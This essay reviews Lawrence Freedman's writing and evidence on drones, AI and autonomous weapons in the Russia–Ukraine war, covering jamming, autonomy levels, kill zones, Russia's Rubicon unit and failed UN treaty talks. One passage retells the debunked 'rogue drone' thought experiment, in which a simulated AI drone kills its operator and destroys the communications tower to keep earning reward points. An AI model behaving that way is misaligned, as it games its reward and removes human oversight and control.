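# Lawrence Freedman's Substack writing on drones and autonomy in the Russia–Ukraine war

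## Who is Lawrence Freedman, and what has he published on drones in this war?

Sir Lawrence Freedman is a British scholar of war and strategy and emeritus professor of war studies at King's College London. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he has covered the war in *Comment is Freed*, a Substack newsletter he writes with his son Sam. He writes a good deal there about drones, which are uncrewed vehicles controlled by a remote pilot, software or both. In this war they are usually aircraft. In a late 2025 interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen, *Lawrence Freedman on the War No One Can Win*, Freedman recalled that the war began with fairly large and expensive drones. Cheap drones came later, in numbers that neither army could have afforded for aircraft or artillery.

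Freedman came to the study of war through technology. He told Times Higher Education in its *Interview with Sir Lawrence Freedman* (2022) that as a student at Manchester he took a course on science, technology and government that covered the nuclear arms race. He then wrote his doctorate at Oxford under Michael Howard, the historian who had founded the war studies department at King's. Freedman became professor there in 1982, when he had four colleagues and about 20 students, and the department now has more than 100 staff and 1,000 students.

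According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Freedman held the King's chair until 2014, became Official Historian of the Falklands Campaign in 1997, and joined the official inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq War in 2009. His books include *Strategy: A History* (2013), *The Future of War: A History* (2017), a study of how past writers predicted war, and *Command* (2022), on the politics of military operations. He told Times Higher Education that other people recreate battles better than he does, and that his strength is showing how decisions come about. His drone posts likewise deal less with engineering than with how governments and commanders use drones.

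According to Freedman and Freedman, in *Why subscribe?*, Sam writes mainly about British policy and politics in the newsletter, and Lawrence about foreign affairs and the history behind them. They publish two or three posts a week, charge £4.50 a month and regularly answer subscribers' questions. Lawrence likes the format because he can write what he wants, at any length, and have it up to date when it appears. But many posts come out within days of the events they discuss, before anyone has had time to establish what happened.

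### The posts, and where to read his case in full

Freedman's main post on AI and war, *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (2023), appeared on 17 June and approaches the question by considering war's character as a violent duel. Five weeks earlier, he had answered questions on the same subject before a House of Lords committee, which published the transcript as *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (UK Parliament, 2023).

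In January 2024 the *New Statesman* reprinted a version of another post, Freedman's *Who is winning?* (2024). It is mainly about how commentators swing between expecting a Russian and a Ukrainian victory. Freedman also wrote that Ukraine planned to build as many as a million drones that year, partly to make up for a shortage of artillery. He passed on a warning from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that Russia was also putting great effort into drones, so Ukraine would have to pay close attention to electronic warfare, the jamming and deceiving of the signals that drones depend on. A month later Freedman was the guest on a Times podcast about cheap drones, robots and AI in the war.

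The posts become more frequent from late summer 2025. Freedman's *The Energy War Intensifies* (2025), published on 31 August, opens with a night when Russia launched 598 drones at Ukrainian cities. Some were decoys and the rest were Shahed-type drones, which are Iranian-designed long-range attack drones. Ukraine shot down 563. In September he wrote about an elite unit of the Russian Ministry of Defence that developed new drones, tested tactics and trained operators. *Russian provocations* (Freedman, 2025), published on 27 September, discusses the drones that had entered Polish and Romanian airspace. In *Will Russians continue to support the war?* (Freedman, 2025), published on 13 November, he answered readers' questions on topics including the future of war and of defence procurement.

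His description of the elite unit matches Rubicon, a drone centre that he has since named as one of Russia's innovative organisations. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) dates its official founding to 2 August 2024 and explains it partly as a reaction to Ukraine's own drone units. Rubicon's first known operation was in Russia's Kursk region, part of which Ukrainian troops had seized that summer. Two commanders told CNN that a well-trained Russian unit, which they could not yet identify, had suddenly begun hunting Ukrainian supply vehicles and drone operators there.

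In 2026 drones became a running theme:

- **11 February.** Freedman's *Is Ukraine's position improving?* (2026) answers readers' questions, among them whether drones can replace infantry.
- **19 April.** Freedman's *Is Ukraine winning the drone race?* (2026) returns to the September post and asks whether Ukraine has retaken the lead from Russia.
- **17 May.** Freedman's *Putin and the Cliff-Edge Fallacy* (2026) sets Ukraine's long-range drone strikes beside Russia's economic troubles. The fallacy is the belief that Putin's regime must at some point reach a limit and stop.
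- **2 June.** Freedman's *Putin's Crimea Problem* (2026) deals with middle-range strikes, meaning attacks on supply routes, depots and command posts behind the front but well short of Russia's distant cities.
- **18 June.** Freedman's *The Kremlin faces some very difficult choices later this year* (2026) is an interview with Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London who has visited Ukraine many times during the war.
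- **12 August.** Freedman's *The war beyond the frontlines* (2026) compares the two sides' long-range campaigns against economic and social targets.
- **22 August.** Freedman's *Will Russia change course without a "cliff-edge" crisis?* (2026) takes more readers' questions, on the front line, Russian casualties and how Britain should spend its defence budget.

Most of this is behind a paywall. Non-subscribers can read only the opening of each post, which usually sets out the recent news and poses a question that Freedman answers in the paywalled part. The exceptions are the January 2024 piece and the February 2026 answers, which the Italian site Astrid reposted at length. For the rest, the best free substitutes are the Lords evidence, the Jacobsen interview and *Shifting Tides in Ukraine*, a podcast that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington recorded with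 him after the May 2026 post. CSIS lists the April drone post beside the episode, and much of the conversation covers the same topics.

### What he says he cannot see

"I'm sitting in London, trying to follow the war in Ukraine," Freedman told Jacobsen. He said information is plentiful but fragmentary, and it is often unclear whom to trust. He singled out the endless videos of one side destroying the other, which never give the whole picture. That warning matters especially for drones, because an attack drone with a camera films its own strike and the army that flew it decides which videos to release, so the public mostly doesn't see the misses.

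When the hosts of the CSIS podcast asked about morale, Freedman said he does not go to the front and was in no position to judge. In Comment is Freed's *Will Putin be forced to announce another mobilisation?* he says he stares at maps a great deal and notes that a map of one town centre can make a minor movement look more important than it is. He prefaced the 2023 post on AI by claiming "no specialist expertise on the technology".

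Freedman wrote in January 2024 that writers have lots of material on Ukraine, good and bad, but very little on Russia, so they tend to assume that Russia can carry on for as long as Putin wishes. He partly makes up for this by reading whatever Putin says, as a guide to the Russian leader's state of mind, and the complaints of Russian military bloggers. In his April 2026 post on the drone race, for example, he relays a report that the Russian defence minister, Andrei Belousov, had told Putin of a "significant" Ukrainian advantage in drones at the front. He labels the report unconfirmed and rightly asks whether the Russian complaints reflect panic, a push to shake up drone production, or an excuse for a stalled offensive.

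He is also wary of forecasts. "I got it wrong early on", he told Jacobsen, without saying which judgement he meant. He may have meant his answer in November 2022, when Times Higher Education asked where the conflict would be in a year. Freedman found it hard to believe that it would be at a similar stage. His most optimistic prediction was that the war would be over and Ukraine would have prevailed; failing that, it might continue at a much lower level. Neither happened. Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive failed, and by January 2024 he was describing a war of endurance and attrition, in which each side tries to wear down the other's soldiers, equipment, economy and will.

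He now says it is better to discuss possibilities and issues than to predict outcomes, and he has little patience with "what if" questions that go far beyond current events. He thought a newspaper column about what would follow if Russia took Odesa was pointless, because Russia had no way of taking it at the time.

Freedman still makes some tentative forecasts. In February 2026 he wrote that he could offer no predictions about how long Russia could keep fighting, but in the same passage he said he would be surprised if the war went on along the same lines into 2027. His instinct was that something would "give" during 2026. A few months later he told the CSIS podcast that Putin might look for a way out before long, but added that this was "not a prediction". These hedges are honest, and sensible given his record, but they also make him hard to prove wrong. His descriptions of what has already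 changed at the front are easier to test, because soldiers and other analysts describe the same events.

### Flying, jamming and autonomy

The drones that make the front line dangerous are mostly FPVs, short for first-person view. An FPV is a small, cheap aircraft, often with four rotors and an explosive charge fixed underneath. The pilot sits in a shelter some kilometres away, usually wearing goggles that show video from the camera in the drone's nose. One radio signal carries the pilot's commands to the drone and another brings the video back. The pilot searches a road or treeline for a vehicle or soldier, then steers the drone into the target.

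A jammer is a transmitter that disrupts those two signals by filling their frequencies with noise. Radio signals weaken quickly with distance, so a modest jammer on a truck can drown out the signal from a pilot several kilometres away. It works best in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is close to the truck and so low that hills and buildings may already block the pilot's signal. A jammer that reaches the pilot's receiver disrupts the picture instead. Satellite navigation can also be jammed, or spoofed with a false signal that gives the drone a wrong position. In *Russia's War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, Shekhovtsov attributes the rapid development of drones in this war mainly to both sides' progress in jamming.

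A fibre-optic cable prevents jamming by replacing the drone's radio link. The drone unreels a hair-thin glass thread as it flies, and pulses of light carry commands and video along it. But the spool adds weight, the thread can snag or snap, and the drone can fly no further than the thread's length. Russia was the first to use FPVs of this kind, according to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025), and they made it harder for Ukraine to protect its supply lines near the front.

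The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, collected reports from September 2025 that Russian forces were using a cheap fixed-wing drone, the Molniya-2, to extend the reach of smaller drones beyond 25 kilometres and to relay their signals from the air. Such a relay still depends on radio, so an enemy can jam it.

The other way to survive jamming is to make the drone depend less on its pilot. Autonomy is the share of a weapon's tasks (navigating, finding a target, deciding to strike) that it performs without a human operator, and it can increase one task at a time. Under plain remote control, the pilot does everything. With navigation software, the drone finds its own way, for instance by comparing the ground below with stored images, and the pilot takes over near the target. Freedman reports that the Hornet, the middle-range drone at the centre of his June 2026 Crimea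 post, has a downward-facing camera for this purpose, so it does not need satellite navigation. It still has pilots, who can control it over long distances through a small Starlink satellite terminal.

With target lock, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software follows that patch of the image and steers the drone into it even if the radio link fails. A person still chooses the target, although the lock may slip to something that looks similar. With target selection, software trained on pictures of tanks, trucks or soldiers searches an area and chooses whatever resembles them. A human may have to approve each strike, may only be able to call one off, or may have no part in it after launch. Approval needs a working link, so a drone built to keep fighting after jamming cuts that link cannot receive approval then.

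*Russian Drone Warfare* judged in November 2025 that AI was in the early stages of helping drone operators on both sides. By 12 June 2026, Small Wars Journal had run the headline "Line Crossed? Fully Autonomous Drones Kill Russian Soldiers". In such a report, "fully autonomous" could describe a drone that an officer sends to one stretch of road behind enemy lines to hit any military truck it finds there, or one that roams widely and chooses which people to attack. In the second case, the human has handed over a much larger decision.

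## What did Freedman expect of drones and AI in 2023?

In 2023 Freedman did not expect armies to hand that larger decision to a machine. He explained why on 11 May in evidence to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, published in full as *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). The open part of his June post adds a little. When he spoke to the peers, the war was in its fifteenth month. He told them he was wary of drawing lessons from an unfinished war, but he kept returning to Ukraine because it was the best evidence available.

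### Layers, first blows and duels

Freedman began by worrying about technological determinism, the belief that new technology dictates how wars are fought and who wins them. He also worried about the hope that a single surprise attack will decide a war.

Freedman responded to determinism by arguing that new technology is layered on top of older methods, which usually still take up most of the effort. Videos he saw on social media showed soldiers in Ukraine fighting almost hand to hand in trenches, much as in the First World War. Others showed Ukrainian troops with iPads using Starlink to receive satellite intelligence and direct artillery fire accurately.

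The new technology also depends on older weapons. Freedman said an infantry company may have a better picture of the battlefield than ever, but this will not help it much if its artillery has no shells. Russia had used up so many of its advanced weapons that it had gone back to artillery barrages and "rather hopeless infantry assaults". Britain had given Ukraine so much ammunition that its own stocks were low. He wanted the Ministry of Defence to identify the specific areas where AI would help, and to keep buying the basics.

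Freedman traced the hope of a decisive first blow to the 19th century, when people believed that one battle decided a war and that surprise was the best way to win it. In British invasion stories of the 1870s, the enemy starts by cutting the telegraph line. The digital version was an "electronic Pearl Harbour", a cyberattack that would black out a whole country. Many people expected one on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded. According to Freedman, Russia tried but failed because the defenders knew the attack was coming and had prepared. He gave Microsoft much of the credit for Ukraine's cyber defences.

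Another of Freedman's examples complicates this. He told the committee that Russia had knocked out Viasat, the satellite service Ukraine was using for communications, right at the start of the invasion. He called this jamming, although Western governments described it as a cyberattack that disabled the service's terminals. Preparation mattered, but Ukraine's recovery also depended on a replacement it did not control. Elon Musk's company supplied thousands of Starlink terminals, and Musk then limited their use for attacks on Russian territory.

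Both arguments rest on Freedman's view of war as a duel. Each side resists and adapts, so a weapon's performance in a demonstration is a poor guide to how well it will work against an enemy who has had time to study it.

This is also why he disliked talk of an AI arms race, which implies that everyone is trying to build the same thing. Freedman thought a second kind of race mattered more, in which one side tries to neutralise what the other has. He thought this race went on daily, for instance between hackers and the people who defend networks. He pointed to the American drones that circled over targets in the war on terror while their operators watched from thousands of miles away. Other countries could try to copy the aircraft, but the method worked partly because "nobody was shooting back".

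Freedman said that improved electronic warfare had made some of the more sophisticated drones "quite problematic", which was why people heard less about Ukraine's Turkish drones. Meanwhile, cheap commercial drones, many of them Chinese, were spreading along the front, where soldiers adapted them, often cleverly. An army could tolerate losing many of these to jamming, and if the enemy used an air defence missile to bring one down, that might even be a good trade. Drones were becoming more important while also becoming cheaper and simpler, which people had not anticipated.

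Of Freedman's arguments from 2023, this one has the firmest evidence, though he qualified it by noting that Ukraine lacked American air power and that the Americans would have fought the war very differently. He also warned that jamming could cut off the data on which AI depends. He did not discuss how jamming also pushes armies towards autonomy, although his own reasoning implied that someone would respond that way.

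### Narrow problems and human control

Freedman's general rule was that AI does well on narrow problems with plenty of information. He thought it was more likely to mislead its users when the information was less reliable, and that its results became more confusing as the problem widened. In the June post, he adds that the data may have gaps or be polluted or corrupted.

He illustrated the rule with driverless cars, which one might trust on a motorway but not in the middle of London, where too many different things can happen. A person who notices something odd may become curious about it, whereas an AI system may discard it as an outlier or go badly off course. Freedman also worried that users could not trace a bad AI answer to its cause. With older computer systems they could usually find the bad data, but they may not know how much weight an AI system gave to each factor.

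Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets and missiles, was Freedman's best example of a narrow problem. The system calculates where each incoming missile is likely to land and which ones are safe to ignore, then checks which interceptors are available and ranks the threats. It has seconds to do all this, so a human could not approve each step in time. Freedman compared it with the Battle of Britain in 1940, when people solved much the same problem by hand. Radar stations and observers sent reports to a control room at Uxbridge, where staff moved markers around a table to work out which fighters could meet which raid.

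Freedman also gave an example from the 1991 Gulf War, when a Royal Navy officer had to decide whether an object heading for an American ship was a missile or an airliner. The officer correctly judged that it was a missile, but nobody could work out how he had known. A later review found that the radar trace had begun at the shore, whereas an airliner would have come from further away. Freedman thought the story, which people usually tell as one about intuition, showed that the clue was in the data, where software could be expected to find it.

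When it came to choosing what to attack, though, Freedman said "you absolutely have to keep humans in the loop", however good the algorithms. He thought AI could still help people decide by quickly assembling the intelligence and legal material for decisions like those in the Kosovo war of 1999, when NATO governments argued at length about which targets were legitimate.

Lord Houghton, a former head of Britain's armed forces, suggested that a commander can never pass moral or legal responsibility to a machine, but may let it act automatically if thorough testing has shown how much harm it could do. Freedman agreed that this was fair, but warned that things go wrong in war.

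Freedman distinguished narrow problems from wide ones and defence from attack, but a narrow task can be part of an attack. Iron Dome's task is both narrow and defensive, so it is acceptable on both counts. An FPV drone with target lock also has a narrow task, following a truck that the pilot has marked, but it does so as part of an attack. Freedman could accept this case, because a person chose the target. The drone that an officer sends to hit any military truck on one stretch of road is a harder case. Its task is still fairly narrow, and Lord Houghton's test might allow it, but no human chooses the particular truck. Freedman's answers do not settle whether that is acceptable.

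Freedman did not think autonomous weapons were an urgent question in 2023. He found it plausible that swarms of drones would one day communicate with each other and attack enemy systems, but he did not think people would let machines make offensive decisions on their own. Lord Fairfax asked him whether any drone in Ukraine had identified and attacked a target by itself. "It just does not happen," Freedman replied. He said that all the imagery showed human operators. This evidence was weaker than he suggested, because footage from a drone's camera can look much the same whether a pilot or software is steering.

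His flat "no" has not held up well. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), from the same week, was more cautious, reporting that humans remained in control for now, if very remotely. His broader expectation, that machines would not soon take over the choice of targets, has held up better.

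The Bishop of Coventry asked whether the speed of AI could make a war escalate. Freedman replied that countries often escalate on purpose, for instance when they are losing. He was more concerned about leaders who escalate because they are confused or an enemy has fed them false information. He said new technology had generally left commanders far better informed than their predecessors, but that people come to trust a system that usually works well, and its mistakes can then do more damage.

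### A rogue drone and a chatbot

In the June post, Freedman discusses a story that had just caused a stir. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had told it at a conference in London that May. In his original version, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...*, a simulated drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each strike. When the operator refused permission, the drone could not score, so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for that, so it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

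No such test took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports the Air Force's denial and Hamilton's admission that he "mis-spoke". The story was a thought experiment from outside the military, although Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible. About two weeks later, Freedman retold the story, with the correction, as an example of scare stories about AI in war.

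Freedman had already addressed what he called "The Terminator" problem in his Lords evidence, where he compared a machine that turns on its own side to friendly fire. Soldiers also kill their comrades when they have poor information and feel threatened. The comparison works for a drone that mistakes a friend for an enemy, but less well for Hamilton's imaginary drone, which correctly identifies its operator and attacks because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. Better battlefield intelligence would not correct that. The War Zone asked why anyone would merely deduct points for such an attack instead of making it impossible.

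The bishop also raised the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and calls to pause development. ChatGPT was then less than six months old. Freedman thought a pause was unrealistic and preferred to teach people what the technology could and could not do. He said chatbots made things up when they ran out of obvious connections, so students might use one for a first draft and then look for its errors. He thought governments could partly control the largest models, because only states and companies with very large budgets could build them. He also suggested that limits on chips and electricity might cause progress to peak.

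AI progress has not peaked since Freedman expressed these views in 2023. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anyone can download Chinese models that are only months behind the best, which makes the control he had in mind harder to exercise. His advice to check a chatbot's work is still sound.

### Could a treaty restrain autonomous weapons?

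Freedman told the committee that he "would not be optimistic" about arms control, because war pushes countries to do what they once agreed to avoid. Despite the enthusiasm for getting rid of landmines, armies were laying great numbers of them in Ukraine. He also found it hard to say what a treaty should stop. Uncrewed vehicles first attracted military attention as a way to probe suspected roadside bombs, and nobody would want to ban that. A drone may need much the same technology to look at a trench as to drop a grenade there.

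He also had practical objections. Ukrainians were improvising weapons outside any state programme, so a government's signature guaranteed less than it used to. Negotiators could easily end up discussing a problem that was months or years out of date. It would be difficult to bring in China, "let alone Russia". Freedman supported broad principles and the application of existing humanitarian law, but expected that countries would have to restrain themselves.

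Diplomats have since made some progress on defining what to regulate. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and whose decisions require consensus. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A bomb disposal robot falls outside that description. But a software update might turn a drone whose pilot picks each target into one that picks its own, so Freedman's point about similar technologies still applies.

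The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting a week later. The report calls for human judgement and control, and for measures on risk and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that the US and Russia had forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. This requirement is very close to the one safeguard Freedman had insisted on.

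The review conference in November ended the same way. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority at first backed negotiations on a binding agreement by 2028. At about two o'clock on the final morning, the text still included a promise to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The countries agreed to continue until 2028 without committing to binding rules. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026.

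Freedman's forecast was right, but politics did more to block a treaty than the problem of definition did. Russia was as difficult as he expected. China, at least in public, welcomed the experts' report and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. The United States, which he had not named as an obstacle, proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The consensus rule let the objectors block an agreement. In the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

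Lord Browne had asked whether Britain was leading the international talks or acting as a brake on them. Freedman said he did not know enough to answer definitively, though he agreed that Britain generally favoured light regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats named Britain among the countries that resisted binding rules in November, which, if true, would make it a brake on the talks. In its September statement, Britain had praised the experts' report and asked for a way forward with "broad support", but had not called for a treaty.

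## How does he say mass drone use changed the fighting?

Freedman thinks drones have mattered in this war mainly because of their numbers. He told Jacobsen that people can now pack an impressive amount into a small drone, but that individual drones had not become vastly more effective. Drones gave both armies mass, and he sees "no other affordable way to do it", though he considers artillery and air power more efficient.

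The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes how one Russian army organised its drone crews along 32 kilometres of front in the summer of 2025. The crews covering the strip from 5 to 10 kilometres beyond the front line received 560 drones a day, or more than 17 per kilometre of front. By the end of the summer, the larger force this army belonged to had limited its crews to 4,000 FPVs a day, so commanders had to ration even cheap drones.

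### From surveillance to infiltration

Freedman attributes the change in tactics to surveillance. He told Jacobsen that drones have made the battlefield transparent, although some of the fog of war remains. This transparency creates the kill zone, a belt on both sides of the front line where drones will probably find and hit anything that stays in view for long.

In late 2025 Freedman put the depth of the kill zone at 10 to 20 kilometres. It had once been only a couple of kilometres, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Kill Zone* (2026), and it has kept growing. In May, the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) put it at 15 to 25 kilometres. By October, Myre's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) put it at 16 to 32 kilometres (10 to 20 miles).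 Freedman's estimate was reasonable when he made it but is now slightly low.

The kill zone makes it very hard to assemble an armoured assault. The Institute for the Study of War found that neither army could mass infantry or heavy equipment within 30 kilometres of the front. Mick Ryan, who visited Ukraine in October 2025, reports in CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* that vehicles could barely move within 15 kilometres of the line, so infantry had to walk 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions. A single tank or gun there could face dozens of attacks in a day. Freedman told the CSIS podcast that the large mechanised assaults of the war's early years now seemed to belong to the distant past.

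Russia turned instead to infiltration. One to three soldiers at a time slip through the kill zone, using trees, ruins and cellars as cover, and meet behind the Ukrainian positions. When enough have gathered, usually about a squad, they attack a strongpoint. They can get through because Ukraine holds its line thinly, with gaps of up to a kilometre between positions. Freedman says a larger garrison would be an easy target for drones. He adds that Ukrainian soldiers often just report that the infiltrators are coming instead of fighting them.

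He acknowledges that Ukraine's lines are thin partly because it is short of soldiers, and that they would probably be thin even without drones. But bad weather gives some idea of how much drones contribute. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025), a senior Ukrainian officer said that 30 to 40 Russians could get into Pokrovsk when rain or fog hampered Ukrainian drones, compared with no more than 10 in clear weather.

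Infiltration also affects Freedman's comparison with artillery. The Kyiv Independent reports that small drones now cause around 80% of battlefield casualties. ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War* gives the same estimate, though it warns that nobody can know the exact number, and links drones' large share of casualties to infiltration. Firing shells at one man makes little sense when an FPV, or a small drone carrying a grenade, can hit him. Drones forced soldiers to spread out, which made drones more efficient than artillery against them. Artillery may still be more efficient against larger targets, but the kill zone has left fewer of those near the front.

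Freedman's description still fits large assaults, but Ukraine has found ways to use a few armoured vehicles despite the drones. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Ukrainian armoured vehicles got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions in the south in March 2026, and that others got two to five kilometres behind them near Borova, in the east, in May. These were small attacks, and the institute did not think either side could yet carry out larger manoeuvres. Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026) likewise warns that an advantage in drones at the front is a long way from a strategic breakthrough.

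### How many drones get through?

Freedman makes the same argument about Russia's long-range attacks on cities. He told Jacobsen that the drones used in these attacks are slow and fairly easy to shoot down, but there are so many that even if the defenders stop 80%, the other 20% can do significant damage.

In August 2026 Freedman quoted President Zelensky as saying that Russia had launched more than 1,560 attack drones in the previous week. If Ukraine had shot down 80% of them, to take an illustrative rate, about 310 would have got through.

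Ukraine did better than that in the two raids for which Freedman gives full figures. It shot down 94% of the 598 drones Russia launched one night in August 2025, and 710 of 753, also 94%, on 13 May 2026. At that rate, about 90 of the 1,560 would have got through. Russia could double that number by launching twice as many drones or by reducing Ukraine's success rate from 94% to 88%. Small improvements in a drone's speed or resistance to jamming can therefore matter a great deal.

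The worst danger of a mass attack is that the defenders' success rate can fall as the number of drones rises, because they run out of ammunition or cannot track so many targets at once. A fixed percentage does not account for this. These figures show no such fall, but two raids are very little evidence. The 598 also included decoys, which Russia sends partly to waste the defenders' ammunition.

A drone can still cause harm after it is shot down. Freedman reports that in the August 2025 raid, drones and missiles that got through hit 13 places and debris fell on another 26. The raid killed 21 civilians.

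Freedman told Jacobsen that the central issue had become drones that shoot down other drones, because they should cost less than air defence missiles. Ukraine's defences also need early warning, some of which comes from the United States. Freedman (2026), in *Ukraine*, mentions reports from 14 October that Ukraine was no longer receiving warnings of incoming missiles and drones. Rannou (2026), in *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv*, reports an analysis that counted more than 630 drones over Kyiv between 1 August and 20 October, twice as many as in the same period of 2025.

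### Rubicon and the Russian lead

In 2023 Freedman said that the race to neutralise an enemy's weapons mattered more than the race to match them. The lead in that race appears to have changed hands twice since the summer of 2025. In his April 2026 post, Freedman recalls that Russia had seemed to be ahead in September 2025 because of its elite drone unit, Rubicon. The well-funded unit methodically targeted Ukrainian supply lines, for example around Pokrovsk, which had been a supply hub for the defence of the Donetsk region.

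Freedman calls the Russian method battlefield air interdiction, which means attacking supply lines and forces just behind the front from the air. Russia combined drones with artillery, missiles and glide bombs, which have wings so that aircraft can release them from a safe distance. The Institute for the Study of War's account of Pokrovsk explains how this wore down the defence:

- Russian crews attacked vehicles on the supply roads, often with fibre-optic drones that Ukraine could not jam. They hit vehicles on one highway as far as 40 to 50 kilometres behind the front.
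- Ukrainian units began sending supplies by ground robot and by heavy drones that could carry up to 10 kilograms. Rubicon went after those too. By November 2025 it claimed to have hit 11,000 targets that year, more than a third of them drones or ground robots.
- Rubicon also hunted Ukrainian drone crews, who had to work deeper underground and move as soon as they had launched a strike. This opened gaps in the drone defences, and Russian infantry infiltrated through them.

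Rubicon did this with few people. In April 2025 its six main detachments had between 120 and 141 members each, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. But in the wider offensive, Russia committed at least 170,000 troops and took 21 months to advance 39 kilometres to Pokrovsk. The Institute for the Study of War concluded that the final advances would have been impossible without that manpower. Russia eventually took the city, but this did not lead to a breakthrough.

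Sources disagreed about whether Russia was ahead. Frontline commanders told Ryan that Russian drone innovation probably just outstripped Ukraine's. The Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* reported that Ukraine had in effect lost its advantage. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's study of Russia's drone lines says only that Russia narrowed the gap in 2025. Freedman was sensible to write that Russia "appeared" to be ahead.

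### Why did Ukraine recover?

By April 2026 Freedman saw signs that Ukraine had regained the lead, though he noted several distinct races, some closer than others. The Institute for the Study of War agreed in May that Ukraine had an overall advantage in drones. It calculated that Russian forces had advanced an average of 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026, compared with 9.76 in the same months of 2025, excluding areas they had only infiltrated. Drones contributed to this slowdown, but so did Russia's loss of access to Starlink and its difficulty replacing casualties.

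Freedman gave two main explanations for the reversal on the CSIS podcast. The first is that Russia tends to standardise one model and build it at scale, while Ukrainian crews keep changing their drones in response to jamming and new targets. The second is that Russia's leaders had grown complacent.

The point about standardisation is plausible, but Ryan had counted the same practice as a Russian strength six months earlier. Using a few standard models makes training, supply and production easier, whereas Ukraine was using dozens of models, if not hundreds. Both men could be right, because standardisation helps while a model works but becomes a burden once the enemy learns to stop that model. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes a similar pattern, in which Ukraine usually innovates first and Russia copies the idea and scales it up more effectively.

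Fibre-optic drones don't fit Freedman's explanation well. Russia used them first and still led in their development when Ryan visited, but it struggled to make enough, which is the opposite of what Freedman describes. The Institute for the Study of War quotes a Russian military blogger complaining of a shortage. Rubicon doesn't fit either, since it receives equipment directly from manufacturers and tells them what to change, though Freedman did mention it to the podcast as an exception.

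Freedman's evidence for Russian complacency mostly concerns Putin and General Valery Gerasimov, who commands the war. Late in 2025 both kept talking as if Russia were about to break through. In December Putin insisted that Russia held Kupiansk, even though Zelensky had appeared on the town's outskirts. This is good evidence that Putin was receiving false reports about the front, but much weaker evidence that Russia had neglected its drones, because the defence ministry was expanding its drone forces quickly.

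That expansion may have done more harm than complacency did. Rubicon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to roughly 5,000 a year later, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute found that it had lowered its standards to do so. It also took drone crews from ordinary units, which probably weakened those units. Meanwhile, Ukraine was killing Rubicon's operators. The Institute for the Study of War dates that campaign to August 2025 at the latest, before Freedman wrote about the unit in September.

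Ukraine also became better organised. In RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine's drone warriors* (2025), the analyst Bob Tollast said Kyiv needed a clear, centralised plan to counter Rubicon. Ukraine had started to centralise. In August 2025 it required every unit to use Delta, software that combines drone video and sensor data into a shared map of the battlefield, and it was placing its brigades under new corps headquarters that could plan larger operations. Freedman contrasts inventive Ukrainians with standardising Russians, but he leaves out that Ukraine recovered partly by becoming more centralised.

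Freedman cautioned that Ukraine's new lead might not last long. The Institute for the Study of War also thought Ukraine had a limited time to exploit its advantage before Russia adapted again.

### Attrition beyond the front

By August 2026 Freedman thought that the war increasingly depended on how much each side could sustain. He reported that in July Russia launched an average of 172 strikes a day on Ukraine, about six times the 28 that Ukraine launched on Russia. July was the deadliest month for civilian casualties since 2022. In the first half of the year the war killed at least 1,396 civilians and wounded 7,978, well over a third more than in the first half of 2025. Drones caused only part of this. In one week Russia launched 1,560 drones, 61 missiles and 1,540 guided bombs.

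Freedman doubts that such attacks will make Ukraine give in. He told the CSIS podcast that, nuclear weapons aside, nobody has yet won a war by bombing cities. Even the Kosovo war of 1999, he said, was "not quite" won this way. People adapt, and the attacks are as likely as not to strengthen their resolve. Those who blame their own government usually can't do much about it. In Germany, for example, the Gestapo was still keeping order at the end of the Second World War, when the cities were in ruins. Freedman allowed that people with little confidence in their government might react differently.

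The history supports his argument better than his evidence from Ukraine, which is mostly what friends there have told him. One said that a massive Russian raid had united Ukrainians on the day a corruption scandal broke. Another admitted worrying in February that the winter might be too much to cope with.

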